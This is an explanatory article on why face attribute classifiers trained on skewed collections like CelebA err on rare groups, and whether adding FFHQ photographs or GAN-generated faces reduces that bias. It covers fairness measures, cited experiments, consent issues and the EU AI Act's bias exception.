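# Adding outside or generated face images to reduce bias in face attribute classifiers

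## How gaps in the training images become errors

A face attribute classifier is a program that predicts a property of a face from a photograph, such as whether the person is blond, smiling or over eighteen. Its uses include face verification and image search (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024, *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification*). The program learns from photographs that people have labelled, which don't represent all groups equally. Collections of celebrity portraits, for instance, contain many blond women and few blond men, and a classifier trained on them tends to make its mistakes on the blond men.

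One remedy is to add face photographs from another collection or artificial faces from an image generator. One such collection, Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), holds 70,000 high-resolution portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Whether either kind of image helps depends on how a gap in the training images causes errors.

### Learning from labelled faces

The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the pixels of an image and outputs a probability, such as 0.7 for "blond". During training, an algorithm compares this probability with the image's label and computes a penalty called the loss, which is small if the network gave the right answer a high probability and large if it did not. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times over all the training images.

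Ordinary training, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), lowers the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Here n is the number of images, f(xᵢ) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is that image's label and ℓ is the loss. Every image has the same weight, 1/n, so a kind of face that makes up 1% of the images has 1% of the weight in the average.

The standard example comes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the counts for its 162,770 training images:

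| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Share blond | 24.2% | 2.0% |

In this example, blond hair is the target attribute, the property that the classifier should predict. Gender is the bias attribute, a property that is correlated with the target in the training images. CelebA records gender as a yes-or-no label, "Male", which reflects how annotators saw the person. Each cell of the table is a group, which contains all the images that share one value of the target attribute and one value of the bias attribute.

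An image is bias-aligned if a rule that uses only the bias attribute would label it correctly, and bias-conflicting otherwise. Under the rule "women are blond, men are not", images of blond women and non-blond men are bias-aligned, and images of blond men and non-blond women are bias-conflicting. The bias ratio is the share of training images that are bias-aligned.

Suppose a training set has 9,900 aligned images and 100 conflicting ones, a bias ratio of 99%. A rule that uses only gender scores 99% overall and 0% on the conflicting images. A classifier that uses hair and is 97% accurate regardless of gender scores two points lower overall, so choosing between them by overall accuracy would favor the rule that ignores hair.

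CelebA is a milder case than its fame suggests. Its bias ratio for blond hair works out at only 55%, because most of the women are not blond either. Gender alone is a poor rule for predicting blond hair, since answering "not blond" to every image would be right 85% of the time. But gender can still cause errors when bad light or a hat makes hair colour unclear. A classifier trained on images in which 98% of the men are not blond then loses little accuracy on average by leaning towards "not blond" for men, but it misclassifies more of the men who are blond.

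In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured 94.9% accuracy on average with ordinary training, but 47.8% on the worst group, blond men. They describe the first figure as an average over groups, but if one of four groups is at 47.8%, the four cannot average more than 87%. The 94.9% must be an average over images, which blond men barely affect because there are so few of them.

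The 47.8% also depends on how the training settings were chosen. Basu and colleagues fixed theirs in advance, whereas Idrissi and colleagues started from the same type of network, tried 50 random combinations of settings, and reached 79.7% on the worst group with ordinary training. They picked the best version by its worst-group score on a separate set of images with gender labels. Without those labels, the worst-group score of ordinary training fell by 15.6 points on average across their four benchmarks, two of which consist of text. A large gain over ordinary training may therefore partly reflect a weak baseline.

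### Four measures

Overall accuracy hides the problem, so researchers report other figures beside it.

- Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst: if four groups score 96%, 95%, 90% and 48%, it is 48%.
- Bias-conflicting accuracy is the accuracy on the bias-conflicting images alone: if the classifier gets 60 of 100 such images right, it is 60%.
- Average precision ranks all images by the classifier's score and averages, over the true positives, the share of correct images down to that rank: if the two blond faces among five come first and third, it is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.
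- Difference in equality of opportunity is the gap in miss rates between two groups that both have the target attribute: if a classifier misses 5% of smiling women and 30% of smiling men, it is 25 points.

Something close to the last example happened when Zhang and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA images in which most of the smiling faces were women's. The classifier recognised 95.4% of smiling women and 70.1% of smiling men.

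These measures can disagree. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, use average precision to check that a classifier has learned something sensible, and they expect it to fall slightly when the gap between women and men shrinks. A difference in equality of opportunity of zero doesn't by itself show that a classifier is accurate, since one that misses half of the women and half of the men who have the attribute also achieves it.

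### Too few examples, or too easy a shortcut

The blond men of CelebA suffer from two faults at once, and it helps to pull them apart.

Suppose a training set has 10,000 blond women, 10,000 non-blond women, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond men. Half of each gender is blond, so gender gives no clue to hair colour. The classifier may still misclassify other blond men because it was trained on only 100, with their particular haircuts, beards and lighting.

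If CelebA were a hundred times larger, with new people in the same proportions, it would contain 138,700 blond men, which is plenty. But they would still be 2% of the men, and gender would predict whether someone is blond as well as it did before. The problem here is this correlation, which the classifier can use as a shortcut.

A toy simulation by Idrissi and colleagues isolates the shortcut. They gave a simple classifier one feature that matched the class perfectly, a second that matched it less well (a correlation of 0.8) but was four times larger in scale, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The perfect feature could have separated the classes with almost no errors. With ordinary training, the classifier instead relied mainly on the larger, less reliable feature and memorised the noise in the exceptions. It therefore classified the rare training examples correctly but failed on new examples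 of the same kind. When the experimenters discarded common examples until all groups were equal in size, the classifier switched to the perfect feature, even though it had fewer training examples.

Fixing scarcity requires new faces that differ from the existing ones, so a hundred near-copies of one blond man would not help. Fixing a shortcut requires changing the proportions of the training data. Developers can do this without new images by giving rare images more weight (reweighting) or by steering training towards whichever group has the highest loss (GroupDRO). An added face may help with both problems, and developers cannot tell from a rise in worst-group accuracy which one it reduced.

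### Why some correlations do more harm than others

A biased training set does not always produce a biased classifier. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Learning from Failure* using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They coloured the digits so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. They then trained networks to name either the digit or the colour, and tested them on images where the two were unrelated.

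When digit and colour were correlated in the training images, networks trained to identify the digit scored 50.34%, compared with 96.41% without the correlation. Networks trained to identify the colour scored 99.97%, compared with 100%. The correlation was equally strong in both tasks and the unusual combinations were equally rare, so rarity alone cannot explain the drop in digit accuracy. Nam and colleagues conclude that a correlation reduces accuracy when the bias attribute is easier to learn than the target. Colour is easier to learn than shape, so a network that can use colour to predict the digit tends to learn little about shape.

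The training losses are consistent with this account. When the bias attribute was the easier one to learn, the loss on aligned images fell quickly to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images at first rose. The network began to fit the conflicting images only after it had fit the aligned ones. When the tasks were swapped, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

A stronger correlation also lowers accuracy, which for naming the digit fell from 77.63% at a bias ratio of 95% to 35.34% at 99.5%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) combines the strength of the correlation with how easily the shortcut is learned. In an idealised model of a very wide network, the network learns the shortcut first if βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c, where βₛ is the strength of the shortcut feature, β_c is the strength of the real one, and α is the share of aligned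 images. The term 2α − 1 is the correlation between shortcut and label. At α = 0.99, the shortcut is learned first even if it is only slightly stronger than the real feature, while at α = 0.75 it has to be more than twice as strong. Added images that conflict with the bias lower α, so by this formula they can lead the network to learn the real feature first well before the groups are equal.

The effect of a correlation in face images depends on which attributes are easy to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared pairs of CelebA attributes and found gender easier to learn than every other attribute they tested except glasses and hats. "Young" was harder to learn than all but four. A correlation with gender is therefore about the worst kind for a face dataset to have, and a correlation with age should matter less.

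Results on CelebA support the first half of that. Nam and colleagues, again with ordinary training, measured 52.52% accuracy for hair colour on the bias-conflicting images and 70.25% on a test set with all groups equal, which implies about 88% on the aligned images. For heavy make-up, accuracy on the bias-conflicting images, which show men with make-up and women without it, was 33.75%. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would score 50%, so the classifier was relying on gender to predict make-up.

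How well a remedy works also depends on how easy the target attribute is to learn compared with the bias attribute. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added balanced generated faces to the training set, the gap in miss rates between women and men shrank by 3.2 points on average for the 17 target attributes that are harder to learn than gender, and by 0.8 points for the two that are easier. With "young" as the bias attribute, the gap shrank by 2.1 points for the harder targets and grew by 0.2 for the easier ones. These differences are small, but they are in the direction that Nam and colleagues' account predicts.

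This ranking does not always hold. Basu and colleagues tested the reverse pairing, with gender as the target and age as the bias attribute, on UTKFace, a collection of about 20,000 faces labelled with age, gender and ethnicity. They chose the training images so that 90% were either women or boys, leaving only 103 adult men. Ordinary training reached 74.3% on the worst group, but this fell to 31.0% at a bias ratio of 99.9%. If gender were always the easy attribute, the imbalance should have done little harm. Telling a child from an adult may be much easier than applying CelebA's vague label "young", and gender may be hard to see in a small child's face. The ease of an attribute therefore has to be measured for each pair of attributes and each image collection.

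### Who meets these errors

Getting a person's age wrong can do more harm than getting their hair colour wrong. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) describes facial age estimation as predicting a person's age from an image of their face without trying to identify them. Shops and websites compare the estimate with a threshold, which turns the software into a yes-or-no classifier of whether someone is old enough.

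In 2024 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published a test of six such algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from government files. Error rates were almost always higher for female faces than for male ones, and accuracy also varied with the region where people were born. The algorithms have improved since. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, which covers a later round of NIST's testing, reports shrinking differences between demographic groups among the newest entries at the time.

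The gaps have shrunk but not disappeared. One of those entries, from the company Entrust, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for females and 12.8% for males. A false negative occurs when the software judges someone too young who is old enough to pass, and that person then has to prove their age some other way. The difference in equality of opportunity is 6.8 points, this time to the disadvantage of men, even though both rates were among the lowest that NIST had recorded. There is also no single best product to recommend, because the ranking of algorithms changes with the demographic group, the image resolution and the age threshold, according to Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the*.

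The share of the error caused by gaps in the training images is harder to establish. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) traces bias in age verification systems partly to their training data and partly to physical design decisions. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (2026) attributes a gender gap in error on MORPH2, a collection of police mugshots, to 85% of its subjects being men. Both explanations are plausible, but make-up and hairstyle could also make some people's age harder to estimate, even if the training set contained many images of people like them. NIST, which examined only the algorithms' outputs, says the reasons for the higher error on female faces are unknown.

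## Adding photographs from another collection, such as FFHQ

A developer who wants to repair a biased classifier with real photographs has to count the photographs of each group, look for the missing groups in another collection, label and crop the new photographs to match the originals, add them, and retrain. A mistake at any step can cancel the benefit.

### From counting to retraining

Added photographs have to be counted by combination of sex and attribute, such as men with blond hair. *CAT* (Li and Abd-Almageed, 2022) trained an attribute classifier on a version of CelebA with equal numbers of women and men. The gap in miss rates between the sexes was still 10.8 points for blond hair, 33.0 for wavy hair and 35.6 for "big nose", because equal totals don't make each attribute equally common among women and men.

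Raising the blond share of CelebA's men from 2.0% to 24.2%, the share among its women, would take about 20,000 more photographs of blond men, about fourteen times as many as CelebA has. Errors may fall well before the shares are equal, but a few dozen photographs are unlikely to be enough.

Finding blond men requires hair-colour labels, which many collections lack. A developer could label the new collection with an existing classifier, but one trained on CelebA has the same weakness that the developer is trying to fix. The one that Basu and colleagues trained recognised only 47.8% of blond men. Suppose the new collection has 35,000 men, of whom 700 (2%) are blond. Such a classifier would find about 335 of them. If it also mislabelled 1% of the other men as blond, it would add about 343 wrong ones, so about half of its selection would be wrong. A person could remove these mistakes but would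 not recover the blond men whom the classifier missed. Those are probably the men in hats or bad light, whose photographs would have improved the classifier most. Li and Abd-Almageed make a similar objection to labelling generated faces with a classifier trained on skewed data.

Human labellers are slower and do not always agree. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, asked crowd workers to judge the race of 1,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs chosen for racial balance. Their answers matched FairFace's labels 76% of the time. The boundaries between hair colours are also vague. If the people who label the new photographs call sandy-haired men blond and CelebA's annotators did not, the added images train the classifier to give answers that count as errors on CelebA's test images. Deviyani (2022), in *Assessing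 Dataset Bias in Computer Vision*, calls this label bias and distinguishes it from selection bias, where the collections show different kinds of people, and capture bias, where the photographers used different cameras, angles and light.

Cropping removes some of the differences in how the photographs were taken. Yucer, Atapour Abarghouei and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes*, combined FFHQ with CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution subset of CelebA, to train an image generator. They used facial landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, to align every face to the same frame, then reduced all images to 256 × 256 pixels. The same steps would suit a classifier, but they don't remove differences in lighting, background and expression, and they can't add detail that a small photograph lacks.

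The new collection also has its own correlations. *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier* (Li and Xu, 2021) used an image generator to search for changes to a face that alter a classifier's answer when they should not. For a gender classifier trained on FFHQ, one such change was head pose. A developer who adds FFHQ photographs to balance hair colour across genders may therefore introduce an unmeasured link between gender and pose.

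Finally, if every photograph added from FFHQ shows a blond man, the classifier can learn to predict blond hair from features that distinguish FFHQ photographs, such as their sharpness. Adding some non-blond people from FFHQ as well weakens this shortcut.

### What FFHQ contains

Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip company NVIDIA made FFHQ as a benchmark for image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs). According to NVIDIA's *ffhq dataset* page, they downloaded portraits with permissive licences from Flickr and used software to crop and align each face to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Automatic filters removed unsuitable images, and crowd workers took out the remaining statues, paintings and photographs of photographs. NVIDIA warns that the dataset inherits all the biases of Flickr.

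FFHQ has no official attribute labels. Its data file gives each photograph's author, licence and upload date and the positions of 68 landmarks on the face, but not the person's age, gender, hair colour or expression. Other developers have since published labels. In *FFHQ Dataset*, a critical review of the collection, Harvey (2023) mentions one set that covers age and gender and another that also covers emotion, smiling, head pose and facial hair. Anyone who wants a different attribute, or does not trust these labels, will need people or a classifier to label the photographs.

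The unofficial age labels that Harvey reports put about half of the faces (34,854) between 18 and 36, but only 2,126 between 12 and 18 and 2,836 at 60 or over. The usual figures for race come from Maluleke and colleagues, who had crowd workers label 1,000 random FFHQ images and found 69% White faces, 4% Black faces and 27% that were neither. The workers were judging strangers from photographs, and the sample is small. With the margin of error, 4% corresponds to between about 1,950 and 3,650 Black faces in the whole collection.

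Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, measured how far several collections are from an even spread over age, race and gender. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/uᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of faces in category i and uᵢ is the share that category would have if all were equally common. It is zero for an even spread and grows as faces are concentrated in fewer categories. With two categories and natural logarithms, a 90–10 split gives 0.37.

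FFHQ scored 0.449, which for two categories would be a split of about 93 to 7. This comparison is rough because the score averages three attributes with different numbers of categories. The other three photographic collections in the comparison were more skewed, at 0.508 to 0.576. The scores are based on labels from a classifier trained on FairFace, so the classifier's errors carry over into them. The measure also treats each attribute separately, so a collection could score well on both age and race and still have hardly any elderly Black faces.

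Those combinations matter most to someone filling gaps. FFHQ can supply photographs of people who are common on Flickr but rare in the original training set. For example, Basu and colleagues built a training set from UTKFace with only 103 adult men. FFHQ has nearly 57,000 adult faces, so if close to half are men, it can easily fill that gap. Smiling men should be no harder to find.

If half of the faces in FFHQ are male and a tenth of those men are blond, five times the share in CelebA, then FFHQ has 3,500 blond men. Adding them to CelebA would more than triple its number of blond men and raise their share of its men from 2.0% to 6.8%. This might help a good deal, but gender would still predict hair colour.

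FFHQ is least useful for adding faces that combine two rare attributes. If 4% of the faces in every age band are Black, it holds about 85 Black faces between 12 and 18 and about 115 aged 60 or over, so a company that wants to improve an age check for Black teenagers would find very few to add. FairFace is a better source for this, since Patel and Kisku (2024), in *Improving Bias in Facial Attribute Classification*, count 12,233 Black faces in its training images alone. However, *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) found FairFace's groups uneven when race and age are taken together. FFHQ also can't serve as an outside collection for BFFHQ, a deliberately biased benchmark, because BFFHQ's images were taken from FFHQ.

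### What happened when researchers used outside photographs

No published experiment appears to have added FFHQ photographs to a biased attribute training set and measured their effect separately from other changes. A simple experiment would train the same classifier on CelebA alone, on CelebA plus blond men from FFHQ, and on CelebA with its own blond men repeated to match that number, then compare worst-group accuracy. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether new faces do more than extra weight on existing ones. Without such an experiment, the case for FFHQ rests on experiments that differ from it in important ways.

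The most encouraging work is *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), which started from YFCC100M, a public set of Flickr photographs. Kärkkäinen and Joo labelled 7,125 random faces, used these to estimate the racial make-up of each country's photographs, and then adjusted how many they drew from each country so that White faces would not dominate. Later they left out the United States and Europe. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face, and a label was kept if at least two agreed. Kärkkäinen and Joo then trained a model on these labels and checked by hand the images where its prediction differed from the label.

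To test FairFace, they trained the same type of network separately on it and on each of three older collections. They then measured how well each network recognised gender in about 21,000 new faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests.

| Training collection | Faces in it | Accuracy, all faces | Children under 10 | Worst group by race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 | 95.7% | 83.3% | 87.3% (East Asian men) |
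| FairFace, reduced | 9,000 | 92.6% | 76.0% | not reported |
| UTKFace | 20,000 | 90.4% | 65.4% | 73.0% (Middle Eastern women) |
| CelebA | 200,000 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 65.3% (East Asian men) |
| LFWA+ (news photographs) | 13,000 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 43.2% (Black women) |

In the second row, the network did better with 9,000 varied faces than with CelebA's 200,000 celebrity photographs, so the size of the training set cannot explain the advantage. The network trained on FairFace also did better on CelebA's own images, reaching 98.1%, against 97.1% for the one trained on CelebA.

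That is good evidence that the choice of photographs matters, but it doesn't show the effect of supplements, because Kärkkäinen and Joo replaced one training set with another instead of mixing them. A classifier trained on FairFace alone can't use the difference between FairFace and CelebA as a clue. The test also concerns gender, which is easier to learn than most attributes, and crowd workers from the same platform labelled both FairFace and the new faces, which may favour FairFace slightly. Even with balanced training data, East Asian men still trailed Middle Eastern men by almost twelve points, and Patel and Kisku argue that balancing the training set is not enough without changing how the classifier learns.

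Deviyani, in an undergraduate project, came closer to testing whether outside photographs are needed. She balanced a sample of UTKFace without them, by discarding images, by rotating and otherwise altering existing ones, and by generating new ones. Her best classifiers beat a published FairFace classifier on age and ethnicity, though not on gender, and the same pattern held on other collections. The classifiers differed in much more than how their training data was balanced, so the comparison is weak evidence about FairFace's photographs in particular. But it suggests that a developer should try simple alterations of existing images first.

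The nearest study on smiling is Ryu, Adam and Mitchell's *InclusiveFaceNet* (2017). They trained a network to recognise race and gender on a separate, balanced set of faces, then used the features it learned in a smile detector. The smile detector's own training set, 6,171 photographs from the Faces of the World collection, stayed the same. Adding the race features raised the detector's accuracy from 90.57% to 90.96%.

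Even this small gain came partly from using a larger network. A control network with the same number of extra weights but no race features reached 90.80% accuracy, so the features themselves added 0.16 points, or about five of the 3,086 test images. Accuracy stayed at 88.5% for the smallest racial group, which had 523 training photographs, and rose from 90.9% to 91.6% for the largest. Information about race from elsewhere did not make up for the shortage of smiling photographs of the smallest group. Adding more of those photographs might have, but Ryu and colleagues did not test that.

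The study with the most direct design comes from medicine, and it found that adding images from a second source can lower accuracy. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added a second hospital's X-rays and trained again. They tested both versions on images from both hospitals, with four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital. Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of 108 combinations of hospitals and diagnoses (43%), and in 51% when they discarded images at random to keep the training set at its original size. It fell even though the added images came from the hospital that supplied half of the test images, which should have been the best case for adding data.

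They trace the harm to differences in how common a disease is. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8% of the X-rays in one collection and 1.3% in another. A network trained on both can improve its guesses by recognising the hospital from traces of its equipment and predicting pneumonia more often for the first collection. In 37 of the 47 bad cases, accuracy changed as this explanation predicts, rising for the images that such a rule gets right and falling for those it gets wrong. Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved results for an enlarged heart, which is easier to see, but often worsened them for pneumonia. That fits what Nam and colleagues found with coloured digits, where networks relied on the shortcut when the real task was harder.

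It is uncertain how much of this applies to faces. Compton and colleagues added whole collections as they were, whereas a developer who takes blond men from FFHQ chooses every image and can control the proportions. Balancing the proportions doesn't always help, though. When Compton and colleagues discarded X-rays until the disease was equally common at both hospitals, accuracy often improved, but in some cases training on the balanced set gave worse results than training on either the single hospital or the unbalanced pair. Blond hair is fairly easy to see, so it may behave more like the enlarged heart. The risk is greater for subtler attributes, such as whether someone looks young. The sensible precaution is to set aside some original test images and check each group before and after the addition.

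### Consent and the EU rule

The photographers whose pictures are in FFHQ published them under licences that allow reuse, but according to Harvey neither they nor their subjects explicitly consented to the pictures being used to train classifiers, and many of the subjects are children. By August 2023 the owners had deleted or hidden 7,734 of the 67,646 original photographs on Flickr, more than twice as many as in 2019, but the faces remained in FFHQ. NVIDIA offers to remove a photograph if its owner withdraws it on Flickr, or marks it as off limits for computer vision, and then writes to the company. This does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

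NVIDIA also distributes FFHQ for non-commercial purposes only and asks users not to develop face recognition with it. An attribute classifier is not a face recognition system, but Harvey wants conferences to reject work that uses FFHQ for gender estimation too. FairFace avoids the commercial restriction because Kärkkäinen and Joo kept only photographs whose licences permit commercial use, but this does not solve the problem of consent. Harvey recounts in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that the compilers of YFCC100M selected some 100 million pictures by their Creative Commons licences, and a licence records the wishes of the photographer, not of the person in the picture.

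In the European Union, labelling such faces by race also raises a legal difficulty, because data that reveal racial or ethnic origin belong to the "special categories" that data protection law protects most strictly. Age, gender and hair colour are not in these categories, so this rule is less likely to restrict a developer searching for blond men than one searching for Black teenagers. Ordinary data protection law applies to both.

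The EU's AI Act has an exception for correcting bias, which lawmakers rewrote in 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dates from 8 July and is in force. The European Commission had proposed letting the makers and users of all AI systems process sensitive data to correct bias, according to a Council of the EU summary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities objected that such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, the National Law Review reported.

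The new Article 4a keeps that wording. Its first paragraph, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, allows providers of high-risk systems (the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing) to process special categories of data "exceptionally" and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. One condition is that the provider cannot do this effectively with other data, including synthetic data. A provider who wants to add real faces sorted by race must therefore first show that generated faces would not be good enough.

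## Making the missing faces with a GAN trained on the same biased images

A developer who can't find enough photographs of blond men can generate them. The simplest generator to use is one trained on the photographs the developer already has, which avoids new licences and most differences in camera or cropping. This can work if the generator combines the blond hair of the women with the faces of the dark-haired men, even though the collection has too few blond men for the generator as well as the classifier.

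Researchers developed this approach between 2020 and 2022, before text-to-image models became widely available. In 2020, Ramaswamy and colleagues generated pairs of faces that differ in gender but share the target attribute. In 2022, Li and Abd-Almageed proposed CAT (Controllable Attribute Translation), which generates faces with chosen attributes. Both methods add GAN-generated faces to the real photographs.

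### From random numbers to a face

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, often 512 of them, into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, write their shared objective as

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

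where x is a real photograph and E denotes an average. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise this quantity, which means telling real from generated images, and adjusts the generator to lower it, which means making images that the discriminator takes for real. After many rounds the images look like photographs. The process uses no labels for hair, gender or anything else.

The list z is called a latent vector, and the set of all such vectors is the latent space. When the vector changes gradually, so does the face. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, tested whether directions in this space correspond to particular attributes. They generated 500,000 faces with Progressive GAN, an early high-resolution generator, and scored them with an attribute classifier trained on CelebA. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring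 and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and used most of them to fit a flat boundary between the two groups in the latent space.

Such a boundary has the equation w·z + b = 0, where w is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the boundary and b is an intercept. A face's score is w·z + b, its signed distance from the boundary. Adding a positive multiple of w to z raises the score, so the face starts to smile or looks older.

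The boundaries were at least 95.6% accurate on clear cases held out from the fitting. On the whole range of random faces, accuracy fell to 84.2% for gender, 78.5% for smiling and 75.3% for age. A direction can therefore be used to control an attribute, but only roughly.

Directions can also overlap. The dot product of two directions is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Shen and colleagues measured −0.10 for smiling and gender, but 0.52 for glasses and gender, so adding glasses to a woman's face also tended to make it more masculine. They attribute this to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. They correct the first direction, n₁, by subtracting the part it shares with the second, n₂, which leaves n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂.

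### A matching face of the other gender

The method of Ramaswamy and colleagues uses the same correction to build a balanced set of faces:

1. Train a GAN on the biased photographs (they used a Progressive GAN trained on CelebA).
2. Generate 10,000 faces, and label their gender and target attribute with classifiers trained on the original photographs.
3. Fit a boundary for gender, with direction w_g and intercept b_g, and another for the target, with w_t and b_t.
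4. Draw a random vector z and compute a partner z′ that has the same target score and the opposite gender score.
5. Generate both faces and give them the same target label. Repeat this for 160,000 pairs.
6. Train a new attribute classifier on the photographs and the pairs together.

The same GAN works for every attribute, because a new attribute needs only a new boundary. Li and Abd-Almageed point out that some earlier proposals required a new GAN for each bias.

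The partner in step 4 comes from the formula

z′ = z − 2[(w_g·z + b_g) / (1 − (w_g·w_t)²)] (w_g − (w_g·w_t)w_t).

The bracketed term at the end is the gender direction minus its component along the target direction, so moving along it doesn't change the target score. Subtracting this term once lowers the gender score by 1 − (w_g·w_t)², so the formula divides by that amount. The factor of 2 moves the face across the gender boundary to the same distance on the other side.

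A latent space with two dimensions is enough to see it work. Let w_g = (1, 0), w_t = (0.6, 0.8), both intercepts be 0, and z = (1, 0.5). The gender score is 1 and the target score is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The two directions have a dot product of 0.6, so the divisor is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and the bracket is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). The formula gives

z′ = (1, 0.5) − (2/0.64) × (0.64, −0.48) = (1, 0.5) − (2, −1.5) = (−1, 2).

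The gender score is now −1, and the target score is still 1, since −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. Only reflecting the point across the gender boundary would have given (−1, 0.5), with a target score of −0.2. If the target were blond hair, that reflection would have turned a blond woman into a man who is not blond.

The correction requires moving the vector further. In the example it moves 2.5 units instead of 2, and with a dot product of 0.9 it would move 4.6. Shen and colleagues found that moving a vector too far changes the face severely. The attributes most entangled with gender, for which balanced faces would be most valuable, may therefore be the hardest to edit cleanly.

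### What the pairs achieved

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the method on 26 CelebA attributes, with gender as the bias attribute. They judged that 14 of these, such as smiling and black hair, were labelled independently of gender. For these 14, the gap in miss rates between women and men fell from 16.7 to 13.9 points, while average precision fell from 83.9 to 83.0.

The result is modest, but another team reproduced it. *Through a fair looking-glass* (Rajabi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the method with 160,000 generated images in total, as a benchmark for a new method. In that repeat, the gap fell from 16.3 to 14.2 points and average precision fell from 84.3 to 83.1.

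Rajabi and colleagues found that the pairs barely reduced the gap for six attributes that CelebA's annotators seem to have judged differently for women and men, such as "young" and "attractive". The gap went from 24.3 to 24.0 points, and average precision dropped from 79.0 to 76.3. This is unsurprising, because if annotators call a woman young by one standard and a man by another, a pair of matching faces with the same label contradicts the labels in the test set.

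The pairing was essential. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added random generated faces without partners, the gap grew from 16.1 points with no added faces to 19.7. Random faces roughly repeat the proportions of the training photographs. If 2% of the generated men are blond and the classifier that labels them misses half, only 1% of the men are labeled "blond", and the added images link hair to gender more strongly than the photographs did. In each pair, a woman and a man share the same label, so gender can't predict the label even when it is wrong.

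They also tried starting from real photographs. They used inversion, a search for the latent vector whose generated face best matches a given photograph, and then used the formula to generate a paired face of the other gender. These pairs brought no appreciable gain. One likely reason is that inversion works poorly with a Progressive GAN. When Shen and colleagues inverted a photograph of an East Asian person, the generator tended to return a Western face, so inversion can erase the features that made a photograph useful.

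### Labels from annotated seeds

CAT labels its faces using human annotations instead of a classifier trained on the skewed photographs. People mark which faces in a small generated set show an attribute, such as blond hair. The latent vectors of these faces become the seeds.

Each vector has 512 positions, and CAT looks for those that control the attribute. It keeps a position if no two blond seeds differ there by more than 2√2, or if every blond seed differs there from every non-blond seed by more than √2. To make a new blond face, CAT draws a random vector and replaces the values at the chosen positions with those from a blond seed. The new face is given the same "blond" label as the seed.

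Li and Abd-Almageed used StyleGAN2, a later generator that receives the latent vector separately at 14 layers. Early layers control the shape of the face and later ones its colours. For example, CAT changes hair colour only in the layers that handle detail at 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, and the "big nose" attribute only in those at 8 × 8. It can therefore set several attributes at once with little interference between them.

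The search for positions is crude. Two unrelated random vectors differ by less than 2√2 at about 95% of their positions, so the first test rules out few positions unless there are many seeds. If the thresholds are too loose, CAT overwrites nearly everything and the faces become what Li and Abd-Almageed call "cookie-cutter". The automatic labelling also doesn't check that each finished face shows the intended attribute.

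Even so, CAT did well in their comparison. They trained classifiers on four versions of CelebA and tested them on nine attributes. The first version, the baseline, had equal numbers of women and men. The second resampled the existing photographs in different proportions. The third contained matching pairs, and the fourth contained CAT's faces.

| | Baseline | Resampling | Matching pairs | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
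| Average precision, mean of nine attributes | 74.7 | 68.8 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| Miss-rate gap, mean of nine attributes | 23.4 | 9.4 | 19.3 | 8.4 |
| Gap for blond hair | 10.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Gap for "big nose" | 35.6 | 12.7 | 32.7 | 3.9 |
| Gap for "chubby" | 28.7 | 15.0 | 26.6 | 21.2 |

CAT cut the average gap by 15.0 points, far more than the pairs did. But resampling cut it by 14.0 points without any generated faces, and left smaller gaps than CAT for "chubby" and pale skin. Based on the gap alone, training a GAN is hardly justified.

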